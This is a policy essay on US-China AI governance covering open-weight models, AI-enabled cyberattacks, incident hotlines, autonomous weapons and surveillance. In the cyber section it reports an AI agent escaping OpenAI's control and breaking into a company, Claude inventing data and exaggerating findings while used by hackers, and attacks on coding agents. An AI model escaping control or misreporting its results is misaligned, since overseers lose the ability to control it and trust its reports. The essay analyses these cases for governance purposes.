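Open-weight models appeal to countries without a frontier laboratory partly because nobody can withdraw them. A ministry of health can run such a model on its own computers, under its own law and without sending patients' data abroad. If it relied on a closed American or Chinese service, the company or its government could cut the ministry off. The UN panel says that developers in poorer countries have adapted open models to predict crop yields and read medical images, and that open models are easier for outsiders to audit. CAISI, for example,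 could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's cooperation.

China shares these arguments and also has a commercial interest, since its companies have won users around the world by publishing their models' weights. Beijing introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026, but Concordia AI judged them "not the end of open weight". The American position is also mixed. The AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models and OpenAI publishes some, so the United States could hardly demand a general ban.

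Critics answer that open models are catching up too fast. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap in biology is similar, strict safeguards on a closed model give the world about half a year before someone can download an equally capable open model and remove its safeguards.

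Delaying a release is one compromise. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A similar pause for biological tests would catch some dangers before they became irreversible, but only if the company were willing to cancel the release over bad results. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends building refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would ruin it, but no open-weight laboratory has convincingly shown how to do this.

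### Firm promises about weapons, few about models

Governments have recognized this risk in joint statements, but the United States and China have done so together only in general terms. The Bletchley Declaration, which both signed, named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. The 2024 Seoul ministerial statement explicitly named the risk of AI helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, but China did not sign it. China's own framework describes the same danger, so the two governments could probably agree on a similar statement quickly, and their new AI dialogue would be an obvious place to do so.

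States have made much stronger commitments in the weapons treaties than on loss of control, and the treaties apply whether or not a weapon's maker used AI. No comparable agreement covers AI models. The United States and China have not promised each other to test a model for biological uplift before releasing it, or to keep its weights private if it fails the test.

Inspectors verify compliance only with the ban on chemical weapons, and they do not check software. The closest equivalent for AI is the testing that American and Chinese evaluators already do on each other's models. Chinese evaluators depend on American companies for access to closed models, while CAISI, the American evaluator, can study Chinese open-weight models in as much detail as it wants. These tests cannot show what terrorist groups or government scientists do with their own copies of a model.

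## AI-enabled cyberattack

Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons but not hacking, and the governments that fear AI-enabled attacks also run offensive cyber programmes. The United States has a military command for cyberspace, and Britain has a National Cyber Force. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of Chinese contractors whose hacking platforms the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The department says the group's targets included NASA and the US Senate, and that the group worked for a company whose clients included China's security ministry and army.

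A model that can find flaws in software helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them, so governments cannot ban this capability without leaving flaws in their own software. Cybercrime is like the shared accident in the earlier example, since both rivals lose from it. State hacking is more like the rival weapon, which each government would prefer to keep for itself.

### What models could do by late 2026

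In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the model as the culmination of several years of rapid progress in hacking ability. Its main example is Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, but 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, although by its own figures the increase is at least fourteenfold. Models also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

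The panel also cites CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known flaw in real software. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel attributes the top score to "frontier preview models" and does not name Mythos. Because people already knew of these flaws, CyberGym is weak evidence that a model could find new ones or get through a defended network. The Firefox figures are better evidence of discovery, but Mozilla's engineers cooperated and could check the results.

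By September, an American developer had reported that a model anyone could download could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The model was the newest open-weight release from China's Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST called the model the most capable open-weight one for cyber operations so far.

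The two committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their example suggests a gap of about five months, so it is stronger evidence that the gap is short than that it has closed. Britain's AI Security Institute had already estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models.

Those months give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. But the head start mainly benefits organisations that have early access and enough staff to install updates. The UN panel points out that poorer countries rely on foreign software and have little capacity to limit the damage from an attack. AI systems are also targets. In documented tests, attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time.

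It is less clear whether attacks have increased as quickly as the models have improved. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that disclosures of software flaws have reached record levels since June but that nobody has observed a proportionate rise in attacks. Researchers quoted in Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after adopting AI. Both could be right, since the researchers followed particular groups rather than all cyberattacks.

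### What states have agreed to leave alone

The main international rules on state hacking are 11 voluntary norms that experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on at the UN in 2015. All UN members reaffirmed them in 2021. Under the norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyberattacks, and they should help a victim that asks. States have recognized the threat and made a modest commitment, but no one verifies that they comply. How much the norms restrain a government depends on who is attacking and why.

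Governments agree most about cyberattacks by ordinary criminals. At UN talks in July 2026, the EU, Germany and Thailand were among those that called ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the most acute threat, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The General Assembly also adopted a binding treaty in 2024, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. China, Russia and the EU signed it at the opening ceremony in October 2025, but the United States did not.

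Cooperation weakens when a government finds criminals useful, because it has little reason to hand them over. UNIDIR's summary records complaints that state operations, criminal gangs and politically motivated hackers are becoming harder to tell apart, and that states use these gangs and hackers as proxies so that they can deny involvement.

**Attacks on hospitals and power grids.** The norm against attacking critical infrastructure is the clearest commitment states have made about cyberattacks. It applies whether or not an attack uses AI. In July, countries as different as Bangladesh, Ghana and Switzerland raised concerns about essential services. Pacific island states worry about undersea cables because some of these states depend on a single cable.

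However, the norm prohibits only damage that is deliberate and breaks a state's obligations under international law. A state could therefore argue that a power station supplying an army is a lawful target in wartime. Each government also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical.

No UN norm forbids governments from spying on each other, and none of the major powers has offered to stop. But in September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that the US and Chinese governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

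The United States and China now also dispute distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of using it to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (joint advisory on distillation, 2026). The agencies' complaint is that the companies got those answers by querying the models in breach of the terms of use, so it concerns copying and not attacks on computer networks. Beijing told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

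States agree least about hackers who enter a power grid or water system and wait, so that their government could shut it down in a future war. The norm on infrastructure forbids damage, but this kind of intrusion may cause none until a war starts. The victim also cannot easily tell a saboteur from a spy, because both begin by getting in and staying hidden.

In 2024 the United States and its allies said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water and transport networks to prepare for possible attacks. Beijing denied it. In 2019 American officials had told The New York Times that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid, though Trump denied this. AI may now speed up such preparation. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps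 for training AI to support them.

### How AI entered the UN talks

After 2021, a UN working group spent four years discussing how to apply the norms, and its 2024 progress report mentioned AI among the technologies that could affect cybersecurity. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026) traces those discussions. ICT, or information and communications technology, is the UN's usual term for computers and networks. A permanent forum, which UNIDIR (2026) calls the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the group.

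The forum held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. France, Japan, Brazil and other countries described AI as a force multiplier because it speeds up attacks, automates the search for flaws and lets people with fewer resources take part. Australia and Egypt will lead a group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead one on helping countries protect themselves.

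Delegates also asked the Global Mechanism not to duplicate UN talks on AI governance. The request is sensible, but those talks cover only civilian AI. The Mechanism is therefore one of the few places at the UN where governments can discuss how states use AI in cyberspace. Lopez Conte's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) looks for lessons from the cyber talks that could help future talks on military AI.

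Governments disagree about whether AI needs new rules. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to write some, and Russia has long sought a binding treaty on information security. The United States and its allies have generally preferred to apply existing norms. They fear that a new treaty would take years, be impossible to verify and give governments a pretext for controlling online speech.

AI agents expose a gap in the norms, which concern what a state does, supports or *knowingly* allows. A government that does not know a company's agent has escaped has not broken any of them. Under guidance from 2021, which partly fills this gap, a government should take reasonable steps to end an attack coming from its territory once another state notifies it in good faith. The guidance adds that such a notice does not by itself imply that the government is responsible. A new text could apply this explicitly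 to AI agents without reopening the older norms.

### Three attacks and the accusations that followed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

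Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though the models of late 2026 may make such errors less often.

The attribution is the weakest part of the report. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities, but it published no evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic can read the hackers' requests, so it may have good grounds for its conclusion, but outsiders cannot check it. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations.

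The Israeli security firm Dream reported that up to eight AI agents spent four days in July 2026 working through 21 Taiwanese government systems. The agents broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems but named no culprit and reported no disruption, according to Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology.

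Taiwan's restraint is notable because its security bureau blames China for millions of intrusion attempts a day. The case also shows why victims struggle to sort attacks into the categories above. Stealing personnel records is ordinary espionage, but the attackers' interest in a nuclear regulator and energy companies could mean either espionage or preparation for war.

The third case, a series of break-ins at South Korean banks that became public on 30 September 2026, led to an argument about Chinese models. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that the attackers had used AI agents, and officials suspected a Chinese tool called Artex (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By mid-October, the attacks had hit 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms,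 expose 100,000 records*). Regulators had also found security weaknesses at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed, so the attackers may not have needed an especially capable model.

The House committees used the case in their report of 20 November as an early warning about powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. The American security company CrowdStrike had described a mix of Chinese and American tools. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reported that the attacker had combined Artex with models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, the American model Grok, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. CrowdStrike suspected that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The case therefore supports the committees' concern that such tools are easy to obtain, but it is not evidence of an attack by the Chinese state.

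China has similar complaints about American AI. In September its security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that threatened Chinese infrastructure, although he did not claim that anyone had used either against China. His first concern, however, was that AI threatened China's political and ideological security by making rumours easy to produce, which few Western officials would call a cyberattack.

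Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in the autumn that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. A Chinese spokesperson replied that Britain was politicising cybersecurity to suppress China's AI industry, but also called AI-related cyber risks a common challenge for all countries, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Governments on both sides recognise the danger, but each describes it as coming mainly from the other.

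### Would anyone believe it was an accident?

People chose the targets in Anthropic's case. If an AI agent instead attacked a foreign network without orders, no government would have wanted the attack, and both governments might want to stop it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, makes a broader version of this argument in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He warns that AI-powered military systems could start a conflict inadvertently, and that cyberattacks by terrorists could threaten both China and the United States.

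The best argument for the incident channel that the United States and China promised in September is that either government could mistake an attack by an AI agent for an attack by the other. The agent that escaped from OpenAI in July broke into an American company. If it had broken into a hospital in Shanghai instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American servers and found no person giving orders. They might reasonably have suspected the US government and recommended retaliation. Washington would have wanted to explain what had happened before Beijing acted.

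Sceptics can answer that investigators already struggle to identify attackers, and AI removes some of the clues. Hackers' code and working hours used to reveal their habits, but agents built on the same model can behave similarly no matter who runs them. Companies behind closed models can at least search their records. Kang Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report crimes committed with their products, and nobody keeps central records of what people do with models they have downloaded.

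Secrecy also makes it hard to prove that an attack was an accident. A government might have to show how the agent got in, which would reveal both the model's abilities and the victim's weaknesses. Each side has good reason to share very little, because the other might exploit what it learns. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who favours AI talks partly because they help the United States to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

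The hardest problem is that a government caught spying could also call and blame a runaway AI agent. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 serious intrusions from a rival country are accidents, and the rival reports all of them. If it also passes off half of its 90 deliberate attacks as accidents, only about 18% of its 55 calls are true. If it lies about only 5% of the deliberate attacks, about 69% of its calls are true. A channel is therefore useful only if states face serious consequences for lying on it.

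One way to discourage lying is to expect the caller to hand over information a spy would want to keep, such as a list of the machines the agent has entered and the passwords it has stolen. A government that had attacked on purpose would lose its access to those machines, while one whose agent had escaped would lose much less and could provide the list without explaining how the model works.

The victim could also start by telling the other government that an attack was coming from certain computers and asking it to stop the attack. It could do this without deciding who was responsible. UN members already keep a directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents, and the 2021 guidance distinguishes such a request from an accusation. The other government could then shut the agent down without admitting responsibility, and the victim could see for itself whether the attack had stopped.

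A hotline between governments would work best against attacks by AI agents that have escaped a company's control and by criminals whom no government is protecting. It would do little about espionage or preparation for war, because the government receiving the call would have ordered the attack. The United States and Russia set up a direct line for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow continued to deny involvement.

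## Military AI and autonomous weapons

Armed forces use AI for much more than weapons. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, target recommendations, command and control, navigation and routine office work. Governments argue mostly about machines that choose what to attack, and they have come closest to agreement on the use of AI with nuclear weapons.

Military AI could cause a catastrophe if an army used cheap autonomous weapons to kill very large numbers of people, or if faulty software led one nuclear power to misread another. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, China acknowledged the second danger, warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

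### Why armies resist limits

The country that expects to gain most from a weapon also loses most from a limit on it. In the earlier rival-weapon example, the leading state refused a mutual limit for this reason. It is unclear who leads in autonomous weapons, since American companies have the best AI models and Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones. This uncertainty may not make a limit easier to agree on, because each government can believe its own strength will matter more in the end.

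Autonomy also lets a drone finish its attack when the enemy jams the radio link to its pilot, as both armies do in Ukraine. An army that gave up this ability would lose drones to jamming and would have to trust its enemy to give it up too.

Militaries can use the same software for attack and defence. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Few governments want to ban these guns. But software that recognises and tracks a missile is similar to software that guides a drone towards a lorry. A rule would therefore have to restrict how militaries use the software, which is much harder to observe than whether they own it.

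Compliance is hard to verify even at close range. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. The wreckage may not show whether anyone approved the strike. Inspectors could examine the code, but an army would fear that this would also teach them how to jam or deceive its weapons. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between verification and security.

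### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

These objections hardly apply to the decision to start a nuclear war, which no leader wants to hand to a computer. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the principle, so it counts as both recognition and a modest commitment, though they did not agree on any way to verify it.

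The 2024 sentence covers only the final decision, but a leader makes that decision using information from warning systems. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. An army that replaced Petrov with software that passed the alarm on would still comply with the sentence, because a person would make the final decision, although that person might have only a few minutes and a false report to go on.

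The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" arguably covers Petrov's job.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further still in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which are the sensors, computers and links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. The resolution is not legally binding.

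It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear powers voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, explains why six of them did not.

| Nuclear power | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Britain | Against | Same as the United States |
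| France | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the United States |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out other nuclear risks from AI and ignored differences in how countries run their systems |
| India | Abstained | RSIS gives none |
| Israel | Against | RSIS gives none |
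| North Korea | Against | RSIS gives none |

The nuclear powers rejected a demand from other countries about the whole command network, where they think AI could help them. For example, better software might recognise a false alarm sooner and give a leader more time. Their vote does not mean that they want machines to launch missiles, and the Assembly took note of the affirmation by China and the United States and of a similar one by France and Britain. The Assembly mentioned the benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as verifying that a country has given up its weapons, so the American, British and French complaint has some basis.

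RSIS's less flattering explanation is that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid even non-binding expectations about their conduct. Both explanations are plausible. Russia's position is the hardest to judge because it joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 promise, and its objection was about where to hold the discussion. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

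### One drone under three definitions

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. A hypothetical drone illustrates why the definition matters. It carries explosives, patrols a 10-by-10-kilometre area for up to an hour and dives at any military radar it recognises. Its crew choose the area and launch it but do not approve the target. They can call it back until it dives, and its software does not learn during the flight.

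In 2018 China proposed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries enough force to kill
- no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expect

The drone is not a lethal autonomous weapon by the Chinese criteria, even though it can kill and one could argue that no human intervenes after launch. The crew can stop it, it attacks only radars and it does not learn.

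The Pentagon's 2023 directive uses a much broader definition, covering any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The drone clearly qualifies, but the directive does not ban such weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and choosing the area and the type of target may be enough to meet this requirement.

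Supporters of a treaty generally use a definition close to the American one but want binding rules. Many of them follow a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest to certain targets, places and lengths of time. The proposal would probably allow the drone in an area without civilians.

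Now suppose the army reprograms the drone to attack people carrying rifles and removes the crew's ability to call it back.

| Definition | Drone that attacks radars | Drone that attacks armed people |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Not a lethal autonomous weapon | Still not one, because it does not learn and does not attack everyone |
| United States, 2023 | Autonomous, allowed with appropriate human judgment | Autonomous, allowed on the same condition after review by senior officials |
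| Treaty supporters | Autonomous, allowed within limits | Banned |

China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covers only weapons that nobody could stop and that attack indiscriminately. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little. States could probably agree on this ban quickly, but it would leave both versions of the drone in service. Beijing has since suggested separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. This is closer in form to the Red Cross approach, but its effect would depend on where China drew the line.

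### The votes in New York

In 2019 the members of the UN weapons convention, including the United States, Russia, China and India, adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether existing law is enough. The United States, Russia and India have generally argued that it is, or that a treaty would be premature. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law was written for human soldiers and does not specify how much of a decision an army may leave to a machine.

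The General Assembly has backed further work on autonomous weapons by large majorities. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined the opponents, and China abstained. India voted against the first such resolution in 2023. In 2025 it neither opposed nor abstained, so it either supported the text or did not vote.

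The 2025 resolution encouraged more discussion and called on the convention's members to finish a set of elements for a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not ban anything. On the same day the Assembly adopted a broader text on military AI by 167 votes to 5. That text only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, but the United States opposed it too, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the broader text and the nuclear one pioneering efforts to understand the military use of AI.

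The American votes may reflect opposition to the UN as a forum as much as views on the weapons. Two months later the Trump administration also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, although that panel is not allowed to study military uses. Russia's opposition goes back further, and it voted against texts that the Biden administration could accept.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

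The convention's members agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026.

Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven countries had proposed immediate negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted to complete a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. The United States preferred to work toward a non-binding agreement over five years. Russian objections on the last night of the talks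 weakened the final text the most.

China's position is between the two camps. It has not joined the United States and Russia in voting against the autonomous weapons resolutions, but its narrow definition of these weapons would exempt most of those that the treaty's supporters want to control. India prefers to keep discussions in Geneva, where the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule.

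Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while the coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Nakamitsu has a point, because the members had never before promised to write rules by a fixed date. But they have promised only to write a text. No army has to change a weapon before 2028, and the members who weakened the mandate can also block the resulting text.

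Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, without the countries that object. Governments did this with the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They got strict rules quickly, but the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would have the same weakness, and these four countries are among those most able to build such weapons in large numbers.

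The landmine treaty also shows that such promises may not last. In 2025, several of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave it because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined. A government that gives up autonomous drones might well reconsider for the same reason. But by then the treaty had led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines, so an agreement can be worth having even without the great powers.

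### Three summits and a declaration

Other governments have tried to set standards for military AI in general without making new law. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, around 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for governments to use military AI responsibly and keep humans accountable. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

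The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a more detailed "blueprint for action", which repeated the broad promise of human control over actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States but not China. India endorsed neither text.

In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a set of principles, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined. The principles were not binding, so signing would not have required either country to give up a weapon. Their refusal does not show which principles, if any, either government opposed, or whether it simply did not want to be held to a list.

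The United States had earlier promoted its own list of commitments, a political declaration on responsible military AI and autonomy, which it announced at the 2023 summit in The Hague and finished that November. By the end of 2024 almost 60 countries had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China, Russia and India had not. Countries that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, train the people who use them, test them thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included the promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not.

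Most well-run armies would want these measures anyway, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably endangers its own side. That is probably why so many governments accepted them. However, each government judges its own compliance, and the declaration does not require a person to approve individual strikes.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks of 20 November 2026 came as a surprise after A Coruña. Besides the two phrases already compared, about "any military decisions" and "major military actions", AsiaOne reports a third version, in which he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

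The official Chinese account in Xinhua is much more general. It includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. It presents the call as Xi's own statement rather than as a joint position, although it does report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries.

Beijing may have left the military point out because it had agreed to less than Bessent described or did not want to publish the point yet. Xi's general principle is compatible with all three of Bessent's versions. Trump and Xi could settle the question by publishing the same wording when they meet in Miami in December.

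Meanwhile, both countries are preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027, and its commander must be nominated by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to bring the armed forces' scattered drone projects under one headquarters and build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Congress still has to authorise it, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

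This plan is consistent with what Bessent said. An unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground who makes every decision, and the Pentagon's directive on human judgment applies to autonomous aircraft. But the Pentagon has resisted outside limits, and its 2026 dispute with Anthropic was partly over the company's refusal to let its models control fully autonomous weapons. If the new command succeeds, each soldier will also be responsible for many more drones.

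### What "a human involved" requires

Suppose one officer orders 500 drones to attack an enemy division. Approving every strike, at one minute each, would take the officer more than eight hours, which is too slow for any army to want a swarm. The officer could instead watch the attack with the power to stop it, or give the first order and do nothing more.

Bessent's first version, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the AI makes, would probably require the officer to take part in each choice of target. His third would require only a human order to launch. Armies already begin major operations with a human order, so the third version would require almost no change from either country. It would still rule out a system that started a war by itself, which is the most dangerous possibility and the one closest to the nuclear promise.

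Having an officer approve each strike may not protect anyone if the officer has no time to think. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts must examine every target independently. If the officers were right, a human was involved in each of those decisions, but some officers did little more than confirm the software's choice.

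A more useful promise would specify how many strikes one approval may cover, for how long and over what area. It would also specify what the officer must know before approving an attack and whether someone can still stop it. The Red Cross proposal contains several of these limits, and the negotiators in Geneva could adopt them without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Armies could keep a record of each approval to prove they had complied, but they would be reluctant to show it to a rival because it would also reveal how they choose targets.

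## AI-enabled mass surveillance

Mass surveillance resembles the earlier example of domestic control, in which governments had nothing to gain from a mutual ban. Many governments also want surveillance tools to find criminals as well as critics.

### What AI adds

Governments spied on their citizens long before AI, but they needed many people to do it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff in 1989 and perhaps twice as many informers, in a country of about 16 million people. AI replaces much of this labour. Face recognition compares a face on camera with millions of stored photographs, and voice recognition can do the same for voices on phone calls. Other software combines records once kept in separate offices, such as train tickets, bank payments and phone locations. Language models can read messages and pick out complaints about the government, including sarcastic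 ones that a keyword search would miss.

If the people of a country make 50 million ten-minute phone calls a day, listening to all of them would take about a million people working eight-hour shifts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per hour of speech, transcribing and sorting the calls with software would cost about $300 million a year.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI enables authoritarian practices, also stresses that AI reduces the cost and labour involved, and points out that such practices are not confined to authoritarian states. Its example of China's Social Credit System is less convincing, because that system consists mostly of blacklists and company records and does not give every citizen a score.

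False matches matter more to some governments than to others. If cameras scan a million people a day, 100 of them wanted, and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the rest, they will flag about 1,000 innocent people. This is a serious problem for a police force that has to justify its arrests in court. A government that wants to frighten its critics may not mind, because people who think they are being watched censor themselves. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to requests about surveillance, cites an earlier warning that language models could cause such self-censorship by making it cheap to identify dissent.

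### Could surveillance keep a government in power for good?

Surveillance could be catastrophic in the broad sense if it made a bad government permanent. Opponents of a dictatorship have to find one another before they can organise a strike or a protest, and they are most vulnerable while they are few. A government that could read every message could arrest the first dozen organisers before others joined them. It could also watch the generals and ministers who might plan a coup. If nobody in the country could remove the government and no foreign state was willing to, its citizens might lose self-government for good.

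The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found some support for this in China, where local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest. But suppressing local protests for a few years is much easier than keeping a regime in power forever.

The same cameras also catch dangerous people. London's Metropolitan Police reported in July 2025 that live face recognition had led to more than 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the world might need to monitor everyone if one person could someday build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. These are reasons to allow some surveillance, but the worry about permanence remains, because a government can use the same cameras against both murderers and political opponents.

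Dictators seldom fall to popular movements that street cameras could prevent. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's dissidents, but the regime collapsed when Moscow would not send troops and local commanders would not shoot. In 2024 Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh, which had bought plenty of surveillance equipment, fell within weeks once the army refused to fire on protesters.

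Surveillance cannot stop a leader from dying, and totalitarian rule can loosen under a successor. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in 2008 that this happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao. He still guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years.

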